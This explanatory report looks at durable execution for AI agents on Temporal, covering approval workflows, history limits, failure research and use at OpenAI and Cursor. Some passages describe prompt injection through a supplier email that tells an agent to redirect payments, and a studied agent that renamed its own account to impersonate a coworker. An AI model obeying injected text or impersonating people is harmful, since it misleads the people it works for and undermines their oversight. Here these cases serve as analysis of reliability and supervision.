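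A simple program that kept running while it waited for the answer would occupy memory for more than three weeks and lose its place if the machine restarted. On Temporal, the agent first runs an Activity that notifies the manager. The Workflow then reaches a line of code that makes it wait for a decision. Phillip explains in *Reliable document approvals with human-in-the-loop workflows* that the Worker hands the Workflow back to the Service at this point and stops using computing power on it.

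While the agent waits, the Worker can take other jobs, and it eventually removes the agent from its memory. When the manager clicks "approve," the company's software sends a Signal to the Workflow. The Service saves the Signal in the Event History and puts a Workflow Task on the queue. Any available Worker can take this task, replay the loop up to the wait, read the decision and place the order. This is the same procedure as after a crash, and it works whether the wait is five seconds or five months.

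The supplier's delivery notice can arrive as a Signal too. The company may release new code during the three weeks, so the agent's developers also have to plan for the versioning problems that affect any long Workflow.

Temporal's *Human-in-the-loop AI agent* applies the method to a riskier request, "Delete all test data from the production database." The model proposes an action, and if the action counts as risky, the Workflow waits for approval. Each approval carries the identifier of a particular request, and the Workflow ignores an approval with the wrong identifier. Without this check, a late click on an old request could approve a newer, more dangerous one.

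The sample gives up after five minutes without an answer, which would be far too short for the procurement manager. Phillip's example is closer to what an office would need:

- The Workflow sends a reminder every 24 hours, up to three times.
- If the deadline passes, it asks a backup approver.
- If nobody answers, it rejects the request.

The whole process adds roughly 40 to 80 Events to the history.

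Developers have to add the approval step themselves. For tools that run on OpenAI's servers, the integration can call a function the developer writes before the tool runs, and this function can wait for a Signal. But the function in Temporal's sample code logs each request and approves it, so a company that copied the sample unchanged would never block a request at this step.

### How an agent fills up its history

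An agent adds very little to the Event History while it waits, but a lot when it calls a model. Temporal points out that some applications send the full conversation with every model call, so the history contains many copies of the same text.

If each model call adds 100 KB to the history (about 17,000 words of English), the warnings would begin after about 100 calls and the agent would reach the 50 MB limit after about 500.

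The limit of 51,200 Events is much further away. At six Events per Activity, as in the pizza order, a turn with one model call and one tool call adds 12 Events. Phillip's rule of thumb is about eight Events per Activity, or 16 per turn.

| | 12 Events per turn | 16 Events per turn |
|---|---|---|
| Events after 500 turns | 6,000 | 8,000 |
| Turns needed to reach 51,200 Events | about 4,270 | 3,200 |

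On either count, the agent fills 50 MB before the first warning about the number of Events. At 100 KB per call, the agent in Davis's example could not have reached its 1,352nd call in a single run, because its history would have been about 135 MB.

A constant 100 KB is a simplification, since a conversation starts small and grows. If each turn adds 2 KB of text and the program sends the whole conversation with every call, the first call records 2 KB, the second 4 KB and the hundredth 200 KB. The total after *n* calls is *n*(*n* + 1) KB, which reaches 50 MB after about 220 calls. The conversation is then only about 450 KB long, so nearly all of the history is repeated copies.

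Temporal says companies that host its software themselves can raise the history limits. But a large history slows down the Workflow, so it is usually better to record less.

#### Keeping the text somewhere else

Temporal's *External Storage* describes a feature, also called Large Payload Storage, that puts large inputs and results in a separate store, such as Amazon S3, and saves only a short reference in the Event History. When a Worker needs the stored data, Temporal's library fetches it automatically. The feature also avoids the 2 MB limit on a single item.

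By default, it moves only items of 256 KiB or more. An agent that records 100 KB per call would therefore still stop after about 500 calls unless the developer lowers the threshold.

The growing conversation does better with the default. Its first 131 calls stay in the history and take up about 17 MB, and later calls add only references. That is enough to cause warnings but well below the maximum.

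If the separate store is unavailable, Workers can't read the saved text and the agent can't continue. Temporal never deletes anything from the store, so the company running the agent has to set an expiry date. The text must last as long as the Workflow plus the period for which Temporal keeps finished histories, so a 14-day Workflow with a 30-day retention period needs at least 44 days. Deleting the text sooner could make an agent impossible to recover.

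#### Starting a new run

Moving the text elsewhere doesn't reduce the number of Events, so an agent that runs for a very long time also needs Continue-As-New, which starts a new run. In Temporal's example, a customer service chat passes the conversation, the customer's details and the name of the current agent to the new run.

This removes the old copies but keeps the conversation. If the agent with the growing conversation switched just before it reached 50 MB, its new run would start with about 450 KB of text, and every call would record at least that much. The new run would fill up after about 90 calls, and the next one would fill up even sooner. Developers can avoid this by also using the separate store, or by having the agent replace the older parts of the conversation with a summary. A summary also makes each model call cheaper, but it may leave out something the agent needs later.

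### New features for agents

At its San Francisco conference in May 2026, also called Replay, Temporal announced several features that people who build agents had lacked. *Announcing new Temporal capabilities from Replay 2026* (Speare, 2026) lists among them the separate store for large data and an integration for Google's agent framework. Three others change how agents show their progress, handle small jobs and use machines.

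#### Workflow Streams

An Activity normally reports its result only when it has finished, so a user waiting for a long answer would see nothing for half a minute. Most chatbots instead show the text as the model produces it. The first audience question at Davis's workshop was about this, and Temporal had no built-in solution at the time.

Workflow Streams now lets a Workflow send text to the user's app as the model writes it. The Activity collects small pieces of text and sends each batch to the Workflow as a Signal. The Workflow keeps a numbered list of the pieces. The app repeatedly requests any pieces after the last number it received, so it can catch up after losing its connection. These requests are Updates, which are messages to a running Workflow that return an answer.

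If a model call fails halfway, the user may see half of one answer followed by a different one. Schleier-Smith explains in *Workflow Streams* (2026) that most model providers can't resume an interrupted answer, so the retry produces a new one. The app has to detect the retry and remove the old text. The Workflow receives only the complete answer, so the agent's next decision is unaffected.

Streaming also uses up the history quickly. Temporal's *Workflow Streams* suggests sending a batch every 200 milliseconds for a chat, or about 150 Signals for a 30-second answer. At Phillip's rate of about four Events per Signal, this adds about 600 Events, compared with six to eight for the model call.

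Updates have an even tighter limit, because Temporal allows only 2,000 per run. If the app makes one request per batch, a single viewer would reach the limit after about 13 such answers, and two viewers would reach it twice as fast. Any long chat with streaming therefore needs Continue-As-New. Temporal's library helps with the switch, and viewers' apps follow the chat to the new run automatically.

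Temporal says the feature suits tens of viewers per Workflow, not thousands, and is too slow for live voice. Streaming in the OpenAI integration is still experimental.

#### Standalone Activities

A Standalone Activity is a single Activity that runs without a Workflow. Temporal still queues it, retries it and keeps its result for a while. It would suit a job with one model call, such as summarizing a document a customer has uploaded. It costs less on Temporal Cloud than a Workflow with one step, and short jobs finish sooner. The feature was in preview in May and has since become generally available, according to Temporal's *Standalone Activity*.

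A Standalone Activity is poorly suited to running an agent's loop. It has no Event History or Replay, so a retry starts the function from the beginning. If a developer put the whole 14-step agent into one, a failure at step 9 would repeat the first eight steps, unless the developer wrote code to save the agent's progress and skip the finished work.

#### Serverless Workers

The stock-ordering agent uses no computing power while it waits, but a company normally keeps at least one Worker running to respond to the manager's approval. If the company has only a few agents, that Worker is idle most of the time. With Serverless Workers, the company doesn't need to keep one running. When a task arrives and no Worker is free, Temporal starts one in the company's own cloud account. On AWS Lambda, the Worker connects to the Service, does the available work and shuts down.

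In the stock example, the manager's approval would start a Worker, which would replay the loop, place the order and stop. Nothing would run on the company's side for the next three weeks unless there was a message or a timer to handle.

On Lambda, a Worker can run for at most 15 minutes each time it starts. Temporal says this limits individual Activities but not Workflows, which can continue across any number of starts. Most model calls finish well within 15 minutes, but a tool that runs software tests for an hour would not. A company could run that tool on an ordinary Worker or use another provider. Temporal's *Serverless Workers* lists Google's Cloud Run and Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore Runtime as alternatives. Support for Lambda and Cloud Run is in public preview.

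## Which agent failures does it prevent, and which does it leave?

Temporal protects an agent's progress but not the quality of its decisions, so how much it helps depends on whether agents fail more often because of lost progress or bad decisions. In Temporal's press release about the February 2026 round, Abbas, the chief executive, said, "Agentic AI doesn't fail because the models aren't good enough." Abbas blamed the systems around the models and added that agents mostly expose old problems "such as managing state and failures."

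"The systems around them" can mean everything except the model, including the instructions, the tools, the way several agents divide a job and the checks on their work. It can also mean only the software that saves progress and retries failed steps, which is what Temporal sells. The evidence supports the broad claim fairly well, but the narrow one much less.

### Two kinds of failure at the same rate

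Suppose an agent takes 200 steps, each with a 0.5% chance of a temporary fault, such as a dropped connection. If the faults are independent, the chance that a run finishes uninterrupted is 0.995^200, or about 37%.

If the program can try each step up to three times, a step fails for good only when all three attempts fail. The probability of that is 0.005³, or one in eight million, so the chance of finishing all 200 steps rises to 99.9975%. The retries add little work, because an average run needs only one.

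Saving progress also reduces repeated work. A program that started over after every fault would run about 345 steps on average before it completed 200 in a row, while one that repeated only the failed step would run about 201.

Any programmer can write a loop that tries a step three times, but the program loses its place if the machine running it crashes. Temporal's separate record helps in that case. Real faults also tend to cluster rather than occur independently. If a model provider is down for an hour, three attempts within a minute will all fail. Temporal's default policy of retrying indefinitely, with growing pauses, handles such an outage better than a limit of three.

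Suppose instead that the 0.5% is the chance of a wrong decision that looks like success. For example, the agent orders the wrong part, the supplier's system accepts the order, and the tool reports that the step is complete, so nothing triggers a retry. Only 37% of runs will have no such errors, however many attempts the developer allows. Temporal will still complete nearly all the runs, including the 63% that contain an error.

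| What goes wrong in 0.5% of steps | Good runs with one attempt per step | Good runs with three attempts per step |
|---|---|---|
| Always a passing fault | 37% | 99.9975% |
| Half passing faults, half wrong decisions | 37% | 61% |
| Always a wrong decision that looks like success | 37% | 37% |

The table treats every wrong decision as fatal, which is too pessimistic. An agent may notice a mistake later and correct it, and some mistakes don't matter.

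Articles that promote durable execution can blur this distinction. tianpan.co's *Durable Agents* (2026) begins with an agent that succeeds at each step 95% of the time and so completes only 36% of 20-step jobs. It concludes that the solution is durable execution, not better prompts or bigger models. That would follow if every failure were a temporary fault, but some are probably bad decisions by the agent.

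Retries help with wrong decisions if something detects them. Suppose a check after each step catches nine out of ten wrong decisions and sends the agent back to try again. If the check raises no false alarms and each new attempt is as likely to be right as the first, about 90% of the 200-step runs end with no wrong decisions left. Temporal can run the check as an Activity and repeat the step reliably, but the developer has to devise the check, which is usually the hard part.

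Abbas's argument is strongest for very large jobs. Salesforce's *Building Reliable Production AI with Durable Workflows* describes a user who asks for AI output in 10,000 rows of a table, where some rows run into delays, temporary faults or validation errors. At a fault rate of 0.5%, about 50 rows would fail on the first attempt, so a program without retries would almost never finish. With three attempts per row, the chance that any row stays empty is about 0.1%. But if the model gives a wrong answer in 0.5% of rows, the user gets a full table with about 50 wrong entries and no indication of which ones are wrong.

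### What engineers report

Temporal ran its own survey on the subject for *State of Development 2026* (2026), which came out on August 25. It commissioned the survey provider Qualtrics to collect responses from 650 people between April 29 and May 25, then removed the responses it considered low quality and kept 554. About two-thirds of the respondents were in the United States, and most were engineers or engineering leaders. They mainly used agents for writing code, testing code and analysis.

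| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Use agents every day | 80.8% |
| Number of agents they run (median) | 5 |
| Trust or somewhat trust the agents' output | 85.5% |
| Run into issues at least once a day | 41.1% |
| Run into issues "continuously" | 9.0% |
| Say the cost of computing and model use limits them | 79.8% |

Respondents ranked tracking state as the main obstacle to using agents more, followed by debugging and managing costs. This is the survey's best evidence for Abbas's case, since Temporal's software tracks state and its records help with debugging.

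The survey is weak evidence, though, partly because Temporal paid for it. The obstacles to using agents more aren't necessarily the reasons that agents fail. Qualtrics also recruited only people already using agents, which leaves out anyone who gave up on them because the models weren't good enough. Of the respondents, 91.1% say that agents have improved or "revolutionized" their productivity.

The 41.1% figure is not a failure rate either. An engineer whose five agents each do ten jobs a day would average one issue a day if only 2% of the jobs went wrong. The figure also combines crashes with bad answers, which would have to be separated to test Abbas's claim.

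In the independent study *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed practitioners between April and November 2025. Their main results are based on 86 systems that were in production or in a pilot. Reliability was the main difficulty. About 38% of practitioners gave top priority to a category that combines reliability, robustness and scalability, compared with 17% for compliance and 3% for governance.

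By reliability, Pan and colleagues mean consistently correct behavior, which is broader than surviving a crash. Three problems kept coming up in their interviews:

- Teams lacked tests that covered enough of what the agent does.
- Agents made more mistakes as tasks became more complex.
- Older systems, with their security and compliance rules, limited what the agent could do.

Lost progress is not among them, probably in part because the agents did little at a time. About 68% took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and at a fault rate of 0.5% per step, 95% of ten-step runs would finish without any retries. Such agents need crash recovery less than a 200-step agent does, but they may still need a reliable way to wait for the person.

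The same study supports the broad version of Abbas's claim. Teams made their agents reliable mostly by how they designed the surrounding system, for example by setting the order of the main steps in advance, giving the agent read-only access to data, or having an expert approve each action. Some kept using old models because switching to a newer one would break a working agent. The sample overrepresents the researchers' professional networks, and teams may give their agents more freedom now than they did in 2025.

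### What researchers find in failed runs

The best-known classification of agent failures is the 2025 taxonomy by Cemri and colleagues, which covers systems of several cooperating agents. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), it sorts 1,642 recorded runs from seven frameworks into 14 types of failure. These fall into three groups: poor system design, misalignment between agents, and inadequate checking of the work. Typically, an agent ignores its role, forgets something from earlier in the conversation, or approves a wrong result.

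Cemri and colleagues partly agree with Abbas. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes them as writing that better base models "will be insufficient to address the full taxonomy" and that good organization is necessary. But *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reports that an early version of their study also tested clearer roles and better coordination, and those weren't enough either. Saving the agents' progress would not have clarified their roles or improved their checks.

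A later paper, *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), applies the taxonomy to agents that can consult a stronger model and finds similar problems. The most common errors are ignoring another agent's input and verifying results incorrectly.

Mistakes of this kind often raise no error. In *MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tests for multi-agent systems, faulty runs often finished "without emitting any hard error signals," so a retry policy would not have been triggered. In *MASIF* (2026), an AI judge read 680 runs of a web-browsing agent and flagged 1,090 flawed steps, which the paper calls implicit failures. When people audited 45 runs from across the study, they found 21 implicit failures that the judge had missed, so the true number is probably higher.

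#### Would restoring the agent have helped?

The most direct test is in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026), which used Claude, Anthropic's language model, to read 95 failed runs in full and trace each failure to its earliest cause. For each run, Claude also judged whether restoring the agent to its state just before that cause would have been enough.

The answer was yes in 35 of the 95 runs (37%). In 56 runs (59%), the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again.

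Even the 37% is too high an estimate for automatic recovery. After a crash, Temporal continues from the last recorded step, and by then the mistake is part of the record. To go back further, a person has to notice the mistake, find the step where it began and reset the run. The median fault entered 18% of the way through a run, and the median gap between fault and visible failure was 67% of the run. In a 200-step run, a mistake at about step 36 would go unseen until about step 170. A reset would throw away most of the work, and it would not undo anything the agent had done in the outside world.

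In 72% of the failed runs, evidence against the mistaken belief appeared before the failure, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of runs, but none of the responses removed the error. Wang and colleagues conclude that independent judges, task requirements fixed at the start and fresh checks of the agent's beliefs would address most of the failures.

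One of their findings does favor Abbas. In 26 of 58 hand-built runs from one collection (45%), the model provider's content filter shut down the coordinating agent, and the surrounding program then issued a final answer that no agent had written. This result comes from a text search of the logs and doesn't depend on Claude's judgment. The surrounding program clearly handled the error badly. Temporal would record the blocked call as a failed Activity, so the program could not treat it as finished. But a filter may well block the same text every time, so the developer would still have to decide what the agent should do next.

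#### What these studies miss

None of these studies measures how often crashes stop agents in commercial use. They used benchmark runs, many of them short. In the runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the median was 33 steps for the hand-built ones and nine for the automatically generated ones. Researchers also have good reason to rerun tests that crash from unrelated causes, which would keep those crashes out of the data. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) points out that the taxonomy by Cemri and colleagues covers task-level failures, so it omits whole classes of technical fault.

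*MASIF* is also dated, since its web-browsing agent used GPT-4o-mini, a small model far behind current ones. As models improve, wrong decisions should become rarer, so temporary faults would make up a larger share of the remaining failures and Abbas's claim would become more accurate. But companies also tend to give better models longer and harder jobs, which creates more opportunities for both kinds of failure.

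The claim is too strong as a general statement about why agents fail. Marc Brooker of Amazon Web Services takes a more balanced position in *It's time to be right*, arguing that defect rates will limit the use of agents more than their capabilities will. He counts all the defects users experience, whatever their cause, and accepts that a bad surrounding program "can make a great model bad."

Temporal's founders don't seem to regard their software as a complete solution. Four days after the September round, they talked to GeekWire about what it "can and can't do about agents that go off the rails" (Bishop, 2026, *Inside Temporal's journey to a $12.55B valuation*).

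### What recovery leaves open

*Long-horizon agents and durable execution* lists several problems that a durable agent can still have: code changes during a run, outcomes it doesn't see, changes in the world while it waits, gaps in its memory, and text that steers it. The agent that orders parts for a manufacturer could run into all of them.

#### Outcomes the agent doesn't see

Temporal counts an Activity as complete when the tool returns a result, but that result may not show what happens afterward. A supplier's system might accept an order that an employee rejects the next day. If the rejection goes to a mailbox that no program reads, the agent will wait three weeks for parts the supplier never sent.

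Wang and colleagues describe a case like this from a simulated software company. An agent had to ask a coworker named Alex Turner where some code was stored. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner," sent the question to someone else, and was still waiting for an answer 81 turns later, when the run ended.

An Event History could have recorded every tool call in this example as a success. Temporal would also have made it easier for the mistake to continue, because a waiting Workflow uses almost no computing resources. Giving every wait a deadline is a sensible precaution. When the deadline passes, the agent checks whether its message reached the right person or whether the supplier still has the order.

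#### Changes during a wait

After a wait, Replay gives the agent the supplier's original quote, which may be out of date. If the agent gets a quote of $10,000 on Monday and the manager approves it on Wednesday, the supplier may be charging $11,500 by then. An agent that orders immediately would be relying on approval for a price the supplier no longer offers.

*Long-running Agents* (2026) describes the same problem in homemade approval systems, where the notification "gets buried" and conditions have changed slightly by the time the agent resumes. It recommends software that pauses the agent with its full state intact. This preserves the agent's plan and its place in the job, but the facts in the saved state can still go out of date. The developer needs to add an Activity after the approval to request the price again, and send the agent back to the manager if the price has risen too much.

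#### Stale or missing memory

The Event History can preserve every message, but the model receives only the text that the program sends with each call. Models perform worse as a conversation fills their context window, the maximum amount of text they can take in at once. Programs therefore summarize older messages, and *Long-running Agents* warns that the original goal loses detail when programs summarize the summaries. If the summaries omit the manager's instruction to avoid a certain supplier, the agent may order from that supplier even though the instruction is still in the Event History.

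MongoDB, a database company, distinguishes the state of a single run from memory that an agent carries from one job to the next, and says that recovery can restore the wrong information when a company manages both in the same way. For example, a run may read a customer's preferred delivery address on Monday, and the customer may correct it on Tuesday. If the Worker crashes on Wednesday, Replay restores Monday's address, and the agent will use it unless the developer has written the program to look up the address again.

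#### Text that steers the agent

A supplier's email could contain an instruction for the agent to send all future payments to a new account. The model receives the email as text, just like its real instructions, and may follow the instruction in the email. Security specialists call this prompt injection.

Durable execution doesn't protect against this failure and may even prolong the damage. After a crash, Replay reproduces the model's original decision about the email, whereas a program that started over might produce a different one. If the email stays in the conversation, it can also influence every later model call in a job that lasts for weeks.

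Strict permissions would limit the harm. An agent that can't change payment details can't redirect payments, whatever instructions an email contains. On October 6, 2026, Oso, an access-control software company, announced that most of its team was joining Temporal to build authorization for AI agents. The company Tiny bought Oso's existing product. *Fast-growing Temporal hires team from NYC startup Oso* (Cook, 2026) describes the hiring as an expansion of Temporal's security capabilities after the September round.

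In an earlier analysis of 2.4 million workers and 3.6 billion permissions, Oso found that 96% of the permissions went unused. An agent that acts with an employee's full permissions would therefore typically have access to far more than its task requires.

### What the software offers people who supervise agents

Someone has to notice these problems and intervene. Temporal gives that person a record of every step, points where the agent needs approval, and two ways to stop it.

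#### The record

Temporal advertises that customers can trace the steps and failures in an agent's loop. If the agent orders the wrong part, a supervisor can check the Event History to see what input the model received just before it chose that part.

The record also helps developers reproduce the mistake. *AI Agents Do Weird Things (and what to do about it)*, from Temporal's competitor DBOS, explains that when an agent misbehaves after an hour, it is nearly impossible to reach the same point again by starting over, because the model's choices differ each time. With saved steps, the developer can copy the run up to the suspicious step, change something and continue from there. Temporal's reset feature serves a similar purpose.

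One good rerun, however, is weak evidence that a fix worked. If the model makes the mistake one time in five, a rerun without any fix will succeed 80% of the time. The developer would need 14 successful reruns in a row before the chance of an unfixed agent passing them all fell below 5%. The developer also has to stop the copied run from contacting real suppliers, or each test could place another order.

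The record's main limitation is that it shows what the agent did but not whether that was right. A reader can't tell an order for the wrong part from an order for the right one without knowing which part the factory needed.

Reading the record is also slow. The previous section's conversation, which grew by 2 KB per turn, reached about 450 KB, or roughly 75,000 words, before its history was full. At 250 words per minute, a person would need five hours to read it, even without the repeated copies. *Long-running Agents* calls checking 24 hours of an agent's activity "a real human-time problem." Supervisors will have to read samples, search for warning signs, or use another model as a judge, though the audit in *MASIF* found that such a judge can miss errors.

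The record omits some things, such as what happens inside an outside service. Temporal also deletes finished histories after a set period, so a company that expects to investigate old cases has to archive the histories.

#### Approval points

An approval point is more useful than a record for irreversible actions such as payments, because it works before the damage is done. But it covers only the actions the developer selects. An agent that needs approval for each of its 200 steps saves the company little human work, but if it needs approval for only ten, the other 190 go ahead unchecked. Developers can choose the ten most dangerous steps, but they may not foresee every danger; few would have thought to require approval before an agent changed the name on its own account.

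The approver may also see too little to catch a mistake. A procurement manager who gets a request for 5,000 parts at $2 each can judge the price, but can't tell that the agent misread the stock level and the factory needs only 500. Faults usually enter early in a run, so the request may look reasonable even though it rests on an earlier mistake. Showing the stock report next to the price would help, but each request would then take longer to read, and a manager who gets dozens a day may stop reading them.

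Temporal can enforce the wait for approval, and it can record who approved what if the developer includes the approver's name in the Signal, but it can't ensure that the approver thought about the decision.

#### Stopping an agent

Cancellation, one of Temporal's two commands for stopping a Workflow, is a request to stop. The Service adds the request to the Event History and the Workflow code receives it, so the agent can clean up first, for example by withdrawing an order that the supplier hasn't shipped. This requires a functioning Worker and cleanup code written by the developer, and faulty code can fail to act on the request. An Activity that is already running normally receives the cancellation only when it sends a heartbeat, so a tool that doesn't send heartbeats runs until it finishes.

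Termination closes the run immediately, without running any more Workflow code. It works even when the Workflow is stuck or no Worker is available, which makes it the better choice for an agent that is doing harm. But the agent cannot clean up first. Orders stay in place, and a payment already in progress may still go through. A person then has to use the record to work out what needs undoing.

Neither command helps until somebody uses it. With ordinary software, a crash sometimes ends a faulty run. Temporal removes this accidental protection because it keeps a faulty agent running as reliably as a sound one. Shutting down the Worker only pauses the agent, which resumes as soon as a Worker is available again.

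Developers can add automatic limits, such as a maximum number of model calls, a budget or a deadline for the whole run. *Long-running Agents* recommends hard caps on spending because an agent can use up a week's budget for model calls in an afternoon. A cap limits the cost of a runaway agent, but it will also stop an agent that is working properly on an unusually long job, and it won't prevent a single expensive mistake early in a run.

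## Who uses Temporal, and what does OpenAI run on it?

OpenAI runs ChatGPT's image generation on Temporal, along with some of its agents, infrastructure and business processes. The main account is a talk that Kshitij Wadhwa, an OpenAI engineer, gave at Temporal's conference on May 6, 2026. Other large users have published much less, and the largest figure they give is for ordinary software, not agents. Outsiders therefore can't easily confirm how much of Temporal's growth comes from agents.

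### How image generation moved to Temporal

OpenAI added a new image generator to ChatGPT on March 25, 2025. In the first week, 100 million new users signed up and ChatGPT made 700 million images, many of them in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli. OpenAI had planned to give free users access on the first day, but demand from paying users delayed this until March 27.

*Building, launching, and scaling ChatGPT Images* (Orosz, 2025), which draws on interviews with two of OpenAI's engineering leaders, describes the original design as synchronous. Each image started rendering immediately and had to run to the end, and the system couldn't restart it if it was interrupted. The system also couldn't queue requests beyond its capacity, so OpenAI had to turn some away at busy times even though it had spare capacity at quieter ones.

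A night or two after the launch, the team decided to build a version that could queue requests. Building it took a few days and nights, while other engineers kept the old version running. With the new version, free users' requests went into a queue when the load was too high, and the system made those images as capacity became available.

Suppose the system can make 1,000 images a second, and people request 1,500 a second for two hours. The synchronous version would refuse 3.6 million requests. The queued version would accept them all, though someone who joined at the end of the rush would wait an hour. If demand then fell to 700 a second, the queue would clear in three hours and 20 minutes.

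ZenML's *Scaling Agentic Workflows with Temporal Cloud* (2025) is the fullest written account of Wadhwa's talk, though the date given is the year of the migration, not of the talk. According to Wadhwa, OpenAI used Temporal for the queued version and now runs all of its image generation through Temporal Workflows. That is about 1 billion images a week, or roughly 1,650 a second on average.

An ordinary queue could also have spread the load, but Temporal can retry a failed step without the user asking again. OpenAI hasn't published how many images are finished because of these retries.

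The migration put a sudden load on Temporal Cloud too. OpenAI contacted Temporal's support staff around 3 or 4 a.m. on a weekend to ask for emergency capacity, and Temporal's engineers helped with the migration.

### How much OpenAI runs on it

Wadhwa divided OpenAI's uses into four groups: agents, systems that manage infrastructure, connections to outside data, and business processes. OpenAI hasn't published the size of each group, but Wadhwa gave some totals:

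- more than 700 namespaces, up from 650 two weeks earlier
- more than 1,000 types of Workflow
- more than 100 kinds of Worker, each of which can run as many processes
- four engineers on the team that looks after all of this

A namespace is a separate section of Temporal with its own Workflows, access rules, capacity limits and retention period for finished histories. OpenAI has far fewer products than namespaces on Temporal, because its software creates several namespaces whenever a developer asks for one. Each region where the Workers run gets one for testing and one for live use, so a product that runs in both the United States and Europe has four. If every product had four, 700 namespaces would mean 175 products.

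OpenAI's use of Temporal grew 20-fold in the second quarter of 2025 and then tripled in the second half, a 60-fold rise in a year. *Replay '26* (Singh, 2026), a conference report by a Temporal employee, adds that OpenAI only began using Temporal in the first quarter of 2025, so the starting point was probably very low. The 20-fold jump came just after the image launch, and images may account for much of it.

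The later tripling probably better reflects how quickly other OpenAI teams are adopting Temporal. Wadhwa expected usage to double or triple again within six months of the talk. Temporal still gave the 60-fold figure in its September funding announcement, so nothing public shows whether he was right.

### What OpenAI had to build

Temporal Cloud handled OpenAI's volume, but at first each team needed one or two weeks to start using it. Developers had to set up their own Workers, encryption, scaling and monitoring before they could write the program itself. Workflow code changed daily, and developers often broke Replay because they had no easy way to check whether a change would break it.

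The platform team eventually took over everything except the Workflows and Activities themselves. It calls the result a "paved road."

All traffic between OpenAI's Workers and Temporal Cloud goes through a proxy that OpenAI wrote. The proxy checks which service sent a request, directs it to the right region and encrypts its contents before they leave OpenAI. Workflow IDs and search attributes (labels for finding Workflows) stay readable, so using a customer's email address as a Workflow ID would expose it, while an order number would usually be harmless.

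The proxy also lets many Workers share a smaller number of connections. OpenAI writes mostly in Python and needs many Worker processes, and when these connected directly, Temporal had to keep enlarging its network layer.

**Generated Workers.** A developer who needs a new Worker runs a command and enters a name, owner, service tier, namespace and retention period. The command writes all the configuration files. Another program then creates the namespace, sets the permissions and starts the Workers. Because every Worker comes from the same template, the platform team can add a feature to all of them by changing it.

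**Checks on code changes.** OpenAI doesn't use Worker Versioning, the method Temporal recommends to most teams, mainly because it didn't fit OpenAI's system for releasing code. Instead, the platform continuously downloads real histories and runs replay tests on them before it accepts a change. A second check looks for changes to the format of a Workflow's inputs and results, since removing a single field can make new code incompatible with older runs.

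**Caps on usage.** For many namespaces, OpenAI has turned off Temporal's on-demand capacity, and the proxy enforces a fixed limit. This controls costs and stops one large job, such as reprocessing old data, from crowding out other work in a shared namespace. But somebody has to notice when a namespace needs more capacity and request it. Several weeks before major launches, OpenAI runs load tests while Temporal's engineers monitor their own systems.

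#### Was the effort worth it?

Setting up a new use of Temporal at OpenAI now takes less than a day. If it used to take five to ten working days, the platform saves about four to nine days each time. Four engineers work roughly 900 days a year between them, so the platform would need about 100 to 225 new uses a year to save that much time in set-up alone.

That seems plausible at OpenAI, which also gets better security and fewer broken Workflows for the money. A company with five Temporal applications would probably do better with Temporal's own tools. ZenML also warns that such a platform may be excessive for smaller teams.

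The effort of adopting Temporal depends heavily on the organization's size. Replit, which makes an agent that builds software, moved nearly all of its agent's control system to Temporal in a couple of weeks, according to a customer story Temporal published. At the May conference, Singh noticed that engineers mostly asked speakers how to persuade other teams to adopt Temporal and seldom asked about the technology.

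### What other companies run

| User | Work on Temporal | Published scale | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Image generation | About 1 billion images a week | OpenAI |
| Snap | Snapchat Stories | 414 million Stories a day | Temporal |
| Netflix | Software releases, media processing and other internal systems | Over 7 billion Actions a month, 150 teams, 500 namespaces | Netflix, reported by Temporal |
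| Cursor | Coding agents | Over 50 million Actions and 7 million Workflows a day | Cursor |
| Emergent | Agents that build apps | Over 1 billion Actions a month | Temporal |
| Replit | Coding agents, app hosting, web domains | None | |
| JPMorgan Chase | Payments | None | |
| Abridge | Listening software for health care | None | |

Temporal Cloud bills by the Action, an operation such as starting a Workflow or an Activity. The figures in the table measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the users by size.

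Snap's 414 million Stories a day come to 2.9 billion a week, nearly three times OpenAI's count of images. Temporal also quotes a Snap engineering director who calls Temporal Cloud a "highly reliable and scalable foundation for Snap Stories." The quote confirms that Snap uses Temporal Cloud for Stories, but not the 414 million figure.

Netflix started using Temporal in 2020 for one purpose within Spinnaker, its system for releasing software. It moved to Temporal Cloud in 2021 and added Temporal to its recommended tools in 2024, though teams can still choose something else. OpenAI now has more namespaces than Netflix after little more than a year, but the comparison is misleading because OpenAI creates several at a time.

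There is much less evidence for JPMorgan Chase and Abridge. Temporal says the bank runs its software "in regulated production" but doesn't say at what volume. Temporal's *Sitemap* lists two talks about the bank, one on modernizing payments and one on how it evaluated Temporal. It also lists "Agentic ambient active listening," a talk from Abridge, whose software turns doctor-patient conversations into medical notes.

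An article by a16z (Andreessen Horowitz), which led Temporal's February round, also lists several AI companies that "rely on Temporal," including Abridge, Anthropic and Lovable. The article gives no usage figures, and a16z has an obvious interest in presenting a long customer list.

#### Two companies that run agents

At Replit, every agent is its own Workflow. Because Temporal blocks duplicate Workflow IDs, each user session has only one agent. The Workflow starts the agent, shuts it down and can wait for the user to accept a consent message. Temporal mainly describes this supervision of agents and doesn't say whether every model call is a separate Activity. Replit also uses Temporal to put customers' finished apps online and to buy and renew web domains, which are ordinary business processes.

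Cursor, which makes a code editor, is the clearest example of a company running agents on Temporal at scale. According to ZenML's *Building and Operating Agentic AI Coding Products at Scale with Temporal* (2026), a Workflow sends the conversation to the model, runs the tool calls it requests on a cloud virtual machine and returns the results, repeating these steps until the task is finished. By May, these agents were producing more than a third of the code changes that Cursor's own engineers merged.

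Jeremy Stribling, an engineer at Cursor, said that the company's earlier homemade system had a success rate of about 90%, while more than 99% of Activities succeed on Temporal. The improvement may be real, but the two figures aren't comparable, because the first seems to describe agents and the second describes single steps. If each agent takes ten steps and each step succeeds 99% of the time, about 90% of agents will finish without a failure. Temporal retries failed steps, so the share of agents that eventually finish should be much higher, but Cursor hasn't published that figure.

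The move brought new problems. Cursor first gave each agent a Workflow that never ended, and releasing new code meant waiting up to 90 minutes for old Workers to finish. During that time, Workflows switched between old and new code and broke. Even checking an agent's status could fail, because Temporal had to replay the Workflow to retrieve it.

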